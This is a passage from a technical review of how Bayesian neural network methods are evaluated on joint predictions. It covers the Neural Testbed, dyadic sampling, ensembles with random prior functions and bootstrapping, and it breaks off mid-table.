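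$$\ln\frac{P^*}{\hat P}=\ln\frac{P^*}{\bar P}+\ln\frac{\bar P}{\hat P}$$

Averaging over environments, training data and test batches turns the left side into the KL loss relative to the environment and the last term into the KL loss relative to the posterior. The middle term becomes the mutual information between the environment and the test labels, given the training data and test inputs. It measures how much information the test labels would add about the environment beyond what the training data provides.

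The mutual information doesn't depend on the method, so methods rank the same under both references. The proof requires only that the method learned about the environment from the training data alone.

In the earlier example of a coin that always lands the same way, the true environment gives the observed tosses a probability of 1, and the exact posterior gives them 0.5. The mutual information is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69, at every order.

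| Prediction | Order | KL loss relative to the environment | KL loss relative to the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Exact posterior | 10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 10 | 6.93 | 6.24 |

The difference between two methods' scores is the same under both references, but the ratio is not. At order 10, the exact posterior's loss is a tenth of the fair-coin prediction's relative to the environment, but zero relative to the posterior. The testbed papers often divide every score by that of a single network, so these normalised scores would be different under the other reference.

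The environment is the more practical reference, because a synthetic benchmark generates its labels from known probabilities, while the exact posterior usually takes too much computation. But a good method's score against the environment doesn't show how much the method could still improve. For real data neither reference is available, so researchers report the log loss itself, which also leaves the ranking unchanged.

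### Why random test batches become uninformative

For the exact posterior, the KL loss relative to the environment is the mutual information itself. The rules of probability divide it into one term per label:

$$\mathbf d_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\tau}=\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} I\big(y_t;\,\mathcal E\mid D,\ \text{earlier labels in the batch}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the environment, $D$ is the training data, and each term is the information that one more label provides about the environment. The notation omits the inputs, which are known. If the earlier labels give little information about the later ones, each term is close to its value for a label on its own. The joint loss is then close to $\tau$ times the marginal loss and measures almost nothing that the marginal loss doesn't.

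Kirsch and colleagues make the same point using total correlation, the sum of the marginal losses minus the joint loss. They expect it to be negligible in random batches from most curated datasets, because these datasets are deliberately diverse and one photograph's label rarely helps predict another's. They also report that the researchers who proposed a correlation-based score for regression had earlier objected that marginal losses dominate the joint loss.

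Osband and colleagues use a bag of coins to illustrate the problem. Each coin has its own probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each input in a test batch is a coin chosen at random, and its label is the result of one toss. With no training data, the correct marginal prediction for every toss is a 50% chance of heads. Two tosses are dependent only if they use the same coin.

A poor predictor might treat every toss as an independent 50% chance and never learn which coins are biased. Its joint prediction is still exactly right for any batch without repeated coins. With $K$ coins, the chance that a batch of $\tau$ tosses repeats a coin is about $\tau^2/(2K)$, and the predictor's total loss never exceeds $\tau\ln2$, so its excess loss over the exact posterior is at most of order $\tau^3/K$. The actual excess can be much smaller. With 1,000 coins and batches of ten, it is about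 0.0025, out of a total joint log loss of 6.93.

Inputs with many dimensions cause the same difficulty even when every label carries some information about the others. Osband and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, where a weighted sum of the inputs determines the probability of each label. They drew the inputs and the weights from standard normal distributions and set the noise so low that the sign of the sum almost always decided the label. (Their printed formula multiplies the sum by a temperature of 0.01, which would make the labels almost pure noise. Their description and the testbed's own convention both imply division.)

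There were no training data, so the ideal predictor drew weights from their known distribution. The uniform predictor gave each label an independent 50% chance. With batches of ten random inputs, the two predictors' scores were indistinguishable in more than 100 dimensions. Two random inputs are nearly at right angles in that many dimensions, so knowing the label of one gives almost no information about the label of the other. In 100 dimensions, the dependence between ten labels lowers the ideal predictor's loss by only about 0.09, from 6.93.

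In dimensions 5 and above, the ideal predictor's measured loss was more than half the uniform predictor's even at order 10,000, although larger batches ought to help.

This result probably comes from the bias caused by sampling too few networks. It cannot be a property of the exact joint loss, because over 10,000 labels the uniform predictor loses about 6,900, while a predictor that learned from each label in turn would soon estimate five weights accurately and lose only a few tens. The estimates used 10,000 sampled sets of weights, and it is very unlikely that any of them would fit 10,000 almost noiseless labels. Osband and colleagues report that 10,000 samples give reasonable estimates at every input dimension, which is plausible for batches of ten but not for batches of 10,000.

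They are still right that, in practice, small random batches contain too little dependence and large ones need too many sampled networks. They report that random batches of ten also stop being useful in the Neural Testbed once the inputs have more than three dimensions.

### Dyadic sampling

Their solution, dyadic sampling, is to build batches in which the labels are certain to be related:

1. Draw two test inputs at random. These are the anchors.
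2. Choose one of the two anchors at random, ten times over, to make a batch of ten inputs.
3. Draw a fresh label from the environment for each appearance of an anchor.
4. Compute the joint log loss or KL loss of the ten labels.
5. Repeat with new anchors many times and average.

Each anchor appears five times on average, and only one batch in 512 uses the same anchor throughout. On average, half of the 45 pairs of labels in a batch come from the same anchor.

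The repeats also save computation, because each network processes only two inputs. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) multiplies each anchor's log-probability by the number of times the anchor appears. This shortcut requires exact repeats, so it doesn't work with a variant of dyadic sampling that uses slightly altered copies of the anchors. The variant makes little difference to how methods compare.

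Osband and colleagues also considered using a single anchor, which would test whether a method knows how much it could still learn about one input. Using one anchor fails because a predictor can pass while ignoring its inputs. In the bag of coins, suppose a predictor believes that all the coins share one unknown probability of heads. For repeated tosses of one coin, this is exactly as good as the right answer. For tosses of different coins, the predictor wrongly treats each result as evidence about the others. The expected joint log losses for ten tosses show which batches expose which mistake:

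| Predictor | Ten different coins | One coin, ten tosses | Two coins, five tosses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 6.93 | 5.85 | 6.19 |
| Independent 50% chances | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| One shared probability for all coins | 7.45 | 5.85 | 6.76 |

Only batches with two coins distinguish the exact posterior from both others. The logistic regression experiment gave the same pattern. Its third predictor had the right marginals and the right dependence between repeated labels of one input, but also spurious dependence between different inputs. It scored as well as the ideal predictor with one anchor, but with two anchors and ten labels, the ideal predictor scored better than both others at every input dimension tested.

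The argument that two anchors are usually enough relies on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Means and covariances determine such a distribution, and each covariance involves only two inputs. With enough repeated labels per batch, the noise averages out, and a good dyadic score means the method has nearly the right joint distribution for the function's values at the two anchors. If that holds for every pair of anchors, all the means and covariances are nearly right, and so is the whole distribution. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is finite and that both the true posterior and the method's distribution are Gaussian processes with the same normally distributed noise. Neural network classifiers don't generally meet these conditions, and Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic.

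Other researchers have used the procedure. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applied it to predictions of which answers people prefer, using the DeepMind team's code. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) used it to test models that decide which examples to label next.

### Bad predictors that could still pass

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can be designed to do well on dyadic batches and badly on large random ones. For example, suppose there are three coins, each of which always lands on the same side, and the number that land heads is known to be even. The four possible outcomes, no heads or heads on any two of the coins, are equally likely. Any two of the coins are independent, so a predictor that treats all three as independent gets a perfect dyadic score. But it still gives the third coin a 50% chance of heads after the first two are tossed, even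 though their results determine the third. On one toss of each coin, its joint log loss is ln 8 (2.08), compared with ln 4 (1.39) for the correct prediction.

A more common gap is that few dyadic batches contain two inputs that are similar but not identical, such as two photographs of the same unusual breed of dog. In high dimensions, two random anchors usually have little to do with each other. Half of the pairs in a batch test the uncertainty about a single input, and the other half mainly test whether the method predicts a dependence that doesn't exist. The score therefore barely measures whether the method would correctly change its prediction for one input after seeing the label of a related one.

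In a fixed dataset with one label per input, repeating an anchor also repeats its label, so the labels appear to be free of noise. Suppose people are evenly split between two labels for an image. On five repeats of the recorded label, a predictor that gives each label an independent 50% chance has a log loss of 3.47. A predictor that gives a 50% chance to all five labels being the first and 50% to all five being the second has a loss of only 0.69, even though it wrongly implies that people would agree. Osband and colleagues accept the assumption of noiseless labels because a single network was highly accurate on all their datasets, which would be impossible if the labels were mostly noise. On noisier data, the dyadic score would favour methods that treat aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic.

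Kirsch and colleagues criticise dyadic sampling because it essentially tests only how well a model updates on two fixed examples. As a harder test, they propose giving the model new labelled examples, reweighting its sampled networks by Bayes' rule, and comparing the result with a model retrained on the same examples. They tried this with MC dropout on handwritten digits, using 10,000 dropout masks and five new examples at a time.

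When the new examples were especially informative, reweighting lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and raised log loss by 0.16. Retraining on the same examples raised accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered log loss by 0.062. With randomly chosen examples, reweighting changed nothing on average, while retraining still helped.

They suspect that simple sampling fails when a network has so many weights. Informative examples are those that most networks predict poorly, so after reweighting, a few of the 10,000 masks may carry nearly all the weight. The experiment doesn't separate this sampling error from faults in the dropout distribution. It also covered only one method, so it can't show whether the harder test would rank methods differently from dyadic sampling.

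## How the methods compare on joint predictions

Deep ensembles, MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop did no better than a single network when the Neural Testbed scored predictions of ten labels together. SGMCMC did much better, as did ensembles with prior functions, which are fixed random networks whose outputs are added to those of the ensemble members. One DeepMind team produced these results between 2021 and 2023. An earlier regression study by other researchers also ranked dropout and Bayes by Backprop low and accurate sampling high, but it ranked plain ensembles near the top.

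### Tenth-order scores in two dimensions

If a method treats labels as independent, its tenth-order KL loss should be ten times its first-order loss. A lower tenth-order loss means that the method has captured some of the dependence between labels. Osband and colleagues report these averages over all their two-dimensional problems:

| Method | First-order loss | Ten times first-order loss | Tenth-order loss | Difference |
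|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.367 | +0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.28 | 1.356 | +0.08 |
| MC dropout | 0.128 | 1.28 | 1.347 | +0.07 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.375 | +0.09 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.30 | 1.107 | −0.19 |
| Ensemble+ | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.015 | −0.28 |
| SGMCMC | 0.122 | 1.22 | 0.947 | −0.27 |

Ensemble+ is a deep ensemble with prior functions and optional bootstrapping. A hypermodel maps each random vector to the weights of a different network. The testbed's hypermodel also had a prior function.

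The single network's tenth-order loss is 0.077 above the expected 1.29, and rounding explains at most 0.005 of that. The rest is probably sampling error, because the testbed used only ten random problems for each combination of noise level and training-set size. If it drew new problems for each order, the tenth-order ones may have been slightly harder. Ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop show almost the same excess, consistent with a shared cause. The tenth-order losses of these four methods differ by at most 0.028, too little to rank them.

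The other methods have a clearly lower loss than the single network. SGMCMC's loss is 0.420 lower, so it gave the observed combination of ten labels 52% more probability on geometric average. Ensemble+ gave it 42% more and the hypermodel 30% more.

SGMCMC's lead over ensemble+ seems to come from better marginal predictions. Its first-order loss is 0.007 lower, which adds up to 0.07 over ten labels, and its tenth-order loss is 0.068 lower. The two methods therefore gain about the same amount over their own marginal predictions by modelling dependence between labels.

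These differences did not show up in accuracy or ECE. Ensemble+ had the lowest accuracy of the seven methods, 79.0% compared with 79.3% for the single network. It also had the highest ECE, 0.085 compared with 0.078.

At the middle noise level, prior functions greatly improved the ensemble's joint predictions with 30 or fewer training examples, but made little difference with more. The testbed uses training sets of 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, so the small sets make up more than half of the average. For a two-dimensional problem with hundreds of examples, the improvement is likely to be smaller than the average in the table. The advantage of ensemble+ over the plain ensemble also grew with the number of labels predicted together.

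SGMCMC's good score fits the theory that a long enough chain approximates the posterior. But in the testbed, Osband and colleagues made the prior variance proportional to the number of training examples, so the prior weakened as the dataset grew, and the sampler did not target the posterior of one fixed prior. The score therefore shows that this tuned sampler predicts well, but it is weaker evidence of how exact Bayesian inference would perform.

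### Training cost and joint loss

Osband and colleagues also compared joint loss with training time, using the settings that gave each method its best joint score. SGMCMC had the lowest joint loss but took the longest to train. Ensemble+ and the hypermodel came close to that loss with much less training time. The comparison used only CPUs. The benchmark requires little computation by current standards, and evaluating the single network on every problem takes less than three CPU-hours.

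*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), from the same team, ran the testbed again with ten random seeds. Most methods again matched the single network on marginal predictions but differed clearly on joint ones. The comparison included the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one. The epinet takes a random vector as an extra input, and changing the vector changes the prediction. It matched large ensembles on joint predictions with orders of magnitude less computation.

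On these small problems, good joint predictions don't require the method that uses the most compute. A plain ensemble uses about as much compute as an ensemble+ of the same size but predicts less well jointly, so training many networks isn't enough.

### Problems with 100 input dimensions

In their 2022 follow-up, Osband and colleagues generated problems with 2, 10 and 100 input dimensions. The training sets had between 1 and 1,000 examples per dimension, so the largest contained 100,000. They also widened the range of settings for each method, for example by allowing more training steps on the largest datasets.

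In 100 dimensions, with random batches of ten inputs, the methods' joint scores did not differ significantly. With dyadic sampling, which builds each batch from repeats of two random inputs, the scores differed widely and ranked the methods in much the same order as in two dimensions. Some methods also made slightly better marginal predictions than the single network, which none had done in two dimensions.

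The measured benefit of adding prior functions to an ensemble depended heavily on the choice of test batch. Prior functions stopped helping on random batches once the inputs had more than a few dimensions, but they still helped a great deal on dyadic batches. On dyadic batches, the largest training set for which they gave a significant advantage also grew with the number of dimensions. A training set large enough to cover a two-dimensional space can leave most of a 100-dimensional space empty, so networks that fit it equally well can still disagree away from the data.

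Dyadic batches in 100 dimensions rarely contain two similar inputs, so the result mainly shows that ensemble+ and SGMCMC represent uncertainty about individual inputs better, without predicting false dependence between unrelated inputs.

### Ten real datasets

The follow-up also tested the methods on ten real datasets. Three were tabular (iris flowers, wine quality and German credit records), and seven contained images, including handwritten digits and letters, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Osband and colleagues trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and on each full training set, which ranged from 120 to 240,000 examples. They tuned every method separately for each dataset and training set size.

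The methods made similarly good marginal predictions, but their dyadic scores differed greatly. Across methods, dyadic scores on the testbed and on real data had a correlation of 0.94 (confidence interval 0.86 to 0.99). The pattern also held with only the full training sets. The correlation was significant on every individual dataset except Iris.

The seven methods fall into two groups, so the correlation can be high even when the ranking within each group differs. If a second benchmark produced the same seven tenth-order losses as the table above, but with the order of the methods reversed within each group, its correlation with the table would still be 0.87. The real datasets therefore support the division into two groups more firmly than they support any ranking within a group.

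On real data, the dyadic score also favours methods that treat label noise as uncertainty that more data could reduce. This bias probably matters little for clearly written digits but could matter for wine quality, where the labels are human ratings.

The networks in these tests were small and fully connected, even for photographs. Osband and colleagues left out larger image and language tasks because those usually require other architectures. Settings that did better on the testbed also tended to do better on real data, for both marginal and joint predictions, and the relationship was stronger for joint ones. However, they don't recommend using the testbed to tune a method for a real dataset.

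### Changing the network that generates the data

In the original paper, Osband and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on the network that generates the labels. They replaced that network's ReLU units with six other types, including tanh and sigmoid, and separately varied the width of its hidden layers from 5 to 100 units. They kept the settings they had chosen on the original problems and correlated the methods' scores for each pair of generating networks.

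Correlations between generating networks were very high for joint predictions. For marginal predictions, they were high between similar networks, such as ReLU and a slight variant of it, but sometimes negative between very different ones. This is unsurprising, because the methods' marginal scores are so close that a small change can reorder them. Their joint scores differ enough that such changes don't affect the order.

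### Objections to the testbed

Ensemble+ has an advantage on the testbed that no practitioner would have. Its prior functions are drawn from the same distribution that generates the true labelling functions. Where there are no data, its members' predictions therefore vary in much the same way as the possible true functions do.

Even the size of the disagreement can match. The testbed divides the generating network's outputs by a temperature $\beta$, while ensemble+ uses a prior scale of $3/\sqrt\beta$. If the scale multiplies the same raw outputs, the two factors compare as follows:

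| Temperature | Factor applied to the true function | Scale of the prior functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.2 |

At the middle temperature, the prior functions are almost perfect samples of what the true function might be. The match is worse at the other temperatures, but the scale still depends on the noise level, which a practitioner would have to estimate.

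The best evidence against this concern is that the methods performed much the same on real datasets as on the testbed. Nobody knows the process that generated the real labels, so the prior functions can't have come from it. The hypermodel provides weaker evidence. Its prior only resembled the testbed's generating process, with ten units per hidden layer instead of 50, but its tenth-order loss was still 0.260 below the single network's. The reduction for ensemble+ was 0.352, but the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a prior that exactly matches the generating process.

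The experiments with other generating networks would also help if ensemble+ kept its ReLU prior functions while the data came from tanh or sigmoid networks, but Osband and colleagues don't specify whether it did. The 2023 rerun can't settle the matter, because the epinet's prior functions also came from the generating model.

The team chose settings partly by joint loss, which practitioners rarely measure. This gave ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop the same opportunity to improve their joint predictions, so their poor joint predictions are stronger evidence against them than they would be after tuning on marginal loss alone. The team also tried far more settings for Bayes by Backprop than for ensemble+ or SGMCMC, so the number of settings doesn't explain the results. But someone who tunes ensemble+ or SGMCMC on marginal loss alone may get worse joint predictions than the team reported.

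The problems are also very small. Osband and colleagues call the testbed a "sanity check" because failure on such simple problems may reveal a basic flaw, even though success is no great achievement. This is a reasonable argument for testing a method there before trusting it elsewhere, but a method that fails there may still work at larger scale. Small networks trained on a simple two-dimensional problem may converge to nearly the same function from any starting point, while large networks trained on richer data may differ more.

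The original benchmark, the follow-up and the 2023 rerun also share most of their authors and much of their code. Agreement between them rules out some chance effects of sampling, but a questionable choice in their shared design would affect all three.

### A regression study with a different result for ensembles

Before the Neural Testbed existed, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) compared seven methods on regression in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*. They tested how well each method estimates the correlation between a function's values at two inputs. Two of their measures are meant to assess these correlations separately from the quality of the marginal predictions.

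The metacorrelation is the correlation, across many pairs of inputs, between the true posterior correlations and a method's estimates of them. Computing it requires synthetic data for which the true correlations are known. If the true values for three pairs are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a method estimates 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, its metacorrelation is 1, although every estimate is half the true value. The metacorrelation therefore measures how well a method identifies which inputs are most closely related, not how accurately it estimates the overall strength of the correlations.

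Cross-normalised log-likelihood works on real data. It takes the means and standard deviations from a reference model and only the correlations from the method being tested. For a batch of labels $y$, the score is

$$\ln\mathcal N\big(y;\ \mu_{\text{ref}},\ S_{\text{ref}}\,C\,S_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ contains the reference means, $S_{\text{ref}}$ is a diagonal matrix of the reference standard deviations and $C$ is the method's correlation matrix. Higher scores are better.

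For example, suppose the reference gives two labels a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both labels turn out to be 1. A method that predicts a correlation of 0.8 scores −1.88, while one that predicts independence scores −2.84. If the labels are 1 and −1 instead, the method that predicts correlation scores −6.33, and the other still scores −2.84. Both methods make the same marginal predictions, so their scores differ only because of the correlation.

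Wang and colleagues used batches of five inputs that were strongly correlated under the reference model, since random inputs are usually only weakly related. They used each method as the reference in turn and averaged the resulting ranks. They also ran an active-learning test, using each method to choose new training examples that would improve predictions at known test inputs. A separate model then made the predictions, so only the quality of the choices differed. On synthetic data, success on this test had a correlation of 0.76 with the metacorrelation, which suggests that the measures are useful.

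On eight standard regression datasets, the average ranks were as follows, where 0 is best and 6 is worst:

| Method | Rank by cross-normalised likelihood | Rank in active learning, by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.82 | 2.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.91 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 | 2.6 |
| Functional Bayesian network | 2.28 | 2.2 |
| Noisy natural gradient | 3.88 | 3.8 |
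| Bayes by Backprop | 4.36 | 4.3 |
| MC dropout | 4.73 | 3.4 |

The functional Bayesian network places its prior on functions instead of weights. Noisy natural gradient is a variational method that allows correlations between weights, yet it did only slightly better than Bayes by Backprop. Dropout ranked last on five of the eight datasets even though its marginal predictions were good. It came second on a naval propulsion dataset.

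These results support the testbed's low scores for dropout and Bayes by Backprop and its high score for sampling. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a more accurate sampler than SGMCMC and needs more compute, so its results confirm the value of sampling in general rather than of SGMCMC in particular.

The studies may disagree about ensembles because they measured different things. Cross-normalisation replaces each method's total variance, so it penalises an ensemble that is overconfident at every input less than joint log loss does. This correction is partial because the score still depends on how much of the variance the ensemble attributes to noise. Wang and colleagues also tested groups of related inputs, which are rare in dyadic batches. An ensemble could therefore identify related inputs well even though its members disagree too little overall.

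The experiments also differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues used ensembles of 100 networks and trained on a fifth of each dataset, usually far more examples than in the testbed's smallest training sets. They chose settings by marginal performance and tried dropout rates only up to 5%, while the testbed included rates up to 90%. No one has yet tested which of these differences matters, so the evidence against plain ensembles is weaker than the evidence against dropout and Bayes by Backprop, which did badly in both studies.

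### Other tests outside DeepMind

Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, ran part of the testbed themselves. Linearised Laplace starts from one trained network, treats its output as a linear function of small changes in the weights and fits a normal distribution to those weights. They used seven two-dimensional problems and scaled the KL loss so that equal probabilities for both classes score 1:

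| Method | Scaled KL loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.391 ± 0.171 | 91.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 ± 0.163 | 91.6% |
| Laplace, tuned during training | 0.567 ± 0.064 | 91.6% |
| Laplace, tuned after training | 0.643 ± 0.064 | 91.5% |

The ensemble again did not clearly improve on the single network. Laplace did much worse than either, although Kristiadi and colleagues had expected it to do at least as well as the network it started from. They describe the results as preliminary and don't report how many labels they scored together.

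The probit approximation they used for prediction may have contributed. It is a formula for the average class probability at one input, so if they applied it to each label separately and multiplied the results, they removed all dependence between labels. Even then, the loss would be worse than the single network's only if the marginal probabilities had also become less accurate. Other ways of computing the predictions gave similar scores.

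The method in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* avoids this risk by drawing sets of weights and evaluating each set at every input. The poor testbed result may therefore be specific to one implementation. Despite that result, Kristiadi and colleagues found that Laplace was competitive with or better than a tuned Gaussian process at choosing where to evaluate an unknown function.

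*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) gives only indirect evidence about joint predictions, because it measured disagreement between ensemble members and did not score joint predictions. It examined networks for data made up of linked items. Ensembles reduced log loss modestly, almost entirely because averaging made the predictions more accurate. The members computed very similar functions, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell almost to zero. An ensemble like this must give nearly the same joint prediction as a single network, which matches the testbed's result.

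*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses networks with prior functions to select molecules, and cites the DeepMind team's earlier results as evidence that prior functions greatly improve joint predictions. This shows that other researchers find prior functions useful, but the citation adds no independent evidence that they improve joint predictions.

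*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) examines a related property called coherence. A model is coherent if its current prediction equals the average of its predictions after separate updates on possible new data, drawn from the model's own predictions. For example, a model is incoherent if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 but the average probability after these updates is 0.6.

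Exact Bayesian updating is always coherent, but approximate methods may not be. In one example, Reason and colleagues fitted a straight line to inputs clustered away from zero. This makes the line's slope and intercept strongly correlated in the posterior, but a mean-field approximation leaves out that correlation. As a result, the model's current prediction differed from the average of its updated predictions.

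The joint scores above all measure how well a method predicts when it learns from new labels by reweighting its networks. Retraining can give different results, as it did in Kirsch and colleagues' dropout experiment. A tenth-order score therefore doesn't establish whether a method will predict well after retraining.

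## Bootstrapping and random prior functions as sources of diversity

In the Neural Testbed, ensemble+ predicted ten labels jointly much better than a plain ensemble. Besides their starting weights, the members of ensemble+ differ in their prior functions and, with bootstrapping, their training data. Prior functions usually bring a larger gain than bootstrapping in experiments that test them separately. Bootstrapping helps when some labels are noisier than others, or when one setting of the prior functions must be used for many datasets.

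### How to bootstrap an ensemble

Statisticians use bootstrapping to estimate how much a result would change if they collected the data again. They perturb the dataset many times, recompute the result each time and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each member trains on its own perturbed dataset.

The classic perturbation is to resample the training data. Each ensemble member is trained on $N$ examples drawn with replacement from the original $N$, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. A given example is left out with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37%, so each member is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

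A second way is to keep the dataset but multiply each example's loss by a random weight. Member $m$ then minimises

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}W_{n,m}\ln p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The weight $W_{n,m}$ is drawn once for each example and member, then kept fixed throughout training. If the weights were redrawn at every step, they would average out, and all members would minimise the same loss.

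Bernoulli weights keep each example with probability $p$, the keep rate, and otherwise drop it. Dividing the kept weights by $p$ makes the average weight 1, which preserves the balance between data and weight decay. Exponential weights also average 1, but they are always positive, so no example is dropped. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, used Dirichlet weights, which are exponential weights rescaled to a fixed total, because they expected networks to learn better when trained on every example.

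These choices don't all produce the same amount of disagreement. If the result is a simple average of many observations, its spread across members is proportional to the standard deviation of the weights:

| Perturbation | Examples a member never sees | Spread relative to the classic bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 37% | 1 |
| Bernoulli, keep rate 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Bernoulli, keep rate 0.75 | 25% | 0.58 |
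| Bernoulli, keep rate 0.9 | 10% | 0.33 |
| Exponential | 0% | 1 |

High keep rates therefore preserve the data but understate how much the result would vary between datasets. Exponential weights avoid this trade-off.

In regression, one can also add noise to the targets. Each ensemble member gets its own fixed noise, with the same variance as the noise already in the data, and trains on every input.

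### How to add a prior function

Osband and colleagues introduced random prior functions in 2018. For a classifier, the procedure for member $m$ is:

1. Draw a random network $p_m$ and never change its weights.
2. Draw separate random starting weights for a trainable network $g_m$.
3. Add the logits of the two networks, $g_m(x)+\beta\,p_m(x)$, and convert the sum into probabilities. The number $\beta$ is the prior scale.
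4. Train $g_m$ so that the sum fits the data, which may be bootstrapped.
5. Use the sum for prediction as well, with the same $p_m$.

Near the training examples, $g_m$ learns to compensate for its prior function, so the members' predictions agree. Far from the data, the loss does not force $g_m$ to compensate, so the differences between the prior functions remain.

Suppose that far from the data two trainable networks output zero, while their prior functions give logit differences of 2 and −2. The members then give label 1 probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the marginal prediction is 0.5, the same as without prior functions. But if ten repeated labels of that input are all 1, the joint log loss is 1.96 with prior functions and 6.93 without them. For two labels, the losses are 0.93 and 1.39. The benefit grows with the number of labels because the first few identify the better member.

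### Exact posterior samples in linear regression

In linear regression, one can calculate exactly what each ingredient contributes. Suppose $y_n=\theta^\top x_n$ plus normal noise with known variance $\sigma_n^2$, and the prior gives each coefficient mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The posterior is normal, with covariance and mean

$$\Sigma=\Big(\frac{I}{\sigma_0^2}+\sum_n\frac{x_nx_n^\top}{\sigma_n^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \mu=\Sigma\sum_n\frac{x_ny_n}{\sigma_n^2}$$

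A plain ensemble cannot represent any of this uncertainty. Squared error plus weight decay is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum and every member converges to it.

Now let each member add its own noise $z_{n,m}$, with variance $\sigma_n^2$, to the targets. Let it also draw a random vector $\tilde\theta_m$ from the prior and penalise distance from that vector instead of from zero. It minimises

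$$\sum_n\frac{(\theta^\top x_n-y_n-z_{n,m})^2}{2\sigma_n^2}+\frac{\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta_m\rVert^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_m=\Sigma\Big(\sum_n\frac{x_n(y_n+z_{n,m})}{\sigma_n^2}+\frac{\tilde\theta_m}{\sigma_0^2}\Big)$$

The perturbations average zero, so the mean of $\hat\theta_m$ is $\mu$. Its covariance is

$$\Sigma\Big(\sum_n\frac{x_nx_n^\top}{\sigma_n^2}+\frac{I}{\sigma_0^2}\Big)\Sigma=\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Sigma=\Sigma$$

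Each member is therefore an exact sample from the posterior. Osband and colleagues proved this for constant noise, and *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to noise that varies with the input.

The random vector $\tilde\theta_m$ acts as a prior function. If we write $\theta=\tilde\theta_m+\phi$, the prediction becomes the fixed function $\tilde\theta_m^\top x$ plus a trainable function $\phi^\top x$, and the penalty becomes weight decay on $\phi$. This equivalence depends on the model being linear; in a neural network, adding a random function to the output differs from regularizing the weights towards random values.

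The earlier example of estimating a constant shows what each ingredient does. The prior and the noise both have standard deviation 1, and the table gives the standard deviation across members:

| | No examples | 10 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.30 | 0.010 |
| Plain ensemble | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random priors only | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Target noise only | 0 | 0.29 | 0.010 |
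| Both | 1 | 0.30 | 0.010 |

Target noise produces nearly all the disagreement that ensemble members should have once there are data, but none before then. Random prior functions produce the right amount of disagreement before there are data, but their influence fades too quickly as data accumulate. A larger prior scale can correct this, but the right scale is 3.3 for 10 examples and 100 for 10,000, so it needs retuning as the dataset grows.

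### Why random priors alone can fall short

Without noise added to the targets, even a well-tuned prior scale may not reproduce the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ when there are several coefficients. Members then differ only through their random priors, and the covariance of $\hat\theta_m$ is $\eta\,\Sigma^2$, where $\eta$ depends on the prior scale. Squaring $\Sigma$ exaggerates the difference in variance between well-measured and poorly measured directions, and $\eta$ can't correct this because it scales every direction equally.

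Dwaracherla and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the error. For $d$ coefficients, the KL divergence between the posterior and the ensemble's distribution is

$$\frac12\Big[d\ln\eta-\ln\det\Sigma^{-1}-d+\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^{-1}\Big]$$

Next, average this over possible datasets. Because $\ln\det$ is a concave function, replacing $\Sigma^{-1}$ with its average can only lower the result. Let $\gamma_i$ be the expected signal-to-noise ratio of one example along direction $i$, meaning the variance of the signal under the prior divided by the variance of the noise. The average of $\Sigma^{-1}$ then has eigenvalues $(1+N\gamma_i)/\sigma_0^2$. The best $\eta$ is the mean of these eigenvalues, and substituting it gives

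$$\text{expected KL divergence}\ \ge\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+N\bar\gamma}{1+N\gamma_i}$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the mean ratio. The bound is zero if all the ratios are equal and positive otherwise.

Take two directions with ratios of 1 and 0.01, and 100 examples. The mean ratio is 0.505, so the numerator is 51.5 and the denominators are 101 and 2. The bound is

$$\frac12\Big[\ln\frac{51.5}{101}+\ln\frac{51.5}{2}\Big]=\frac12\,(-0.67+3.25)=1.29\text{ nats}$$

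With a prior variance of 1, and data that carry exactly the expected information, the variances are as follows:

| | Well-measured direction | Poorly measured direction |
|---|---|---|
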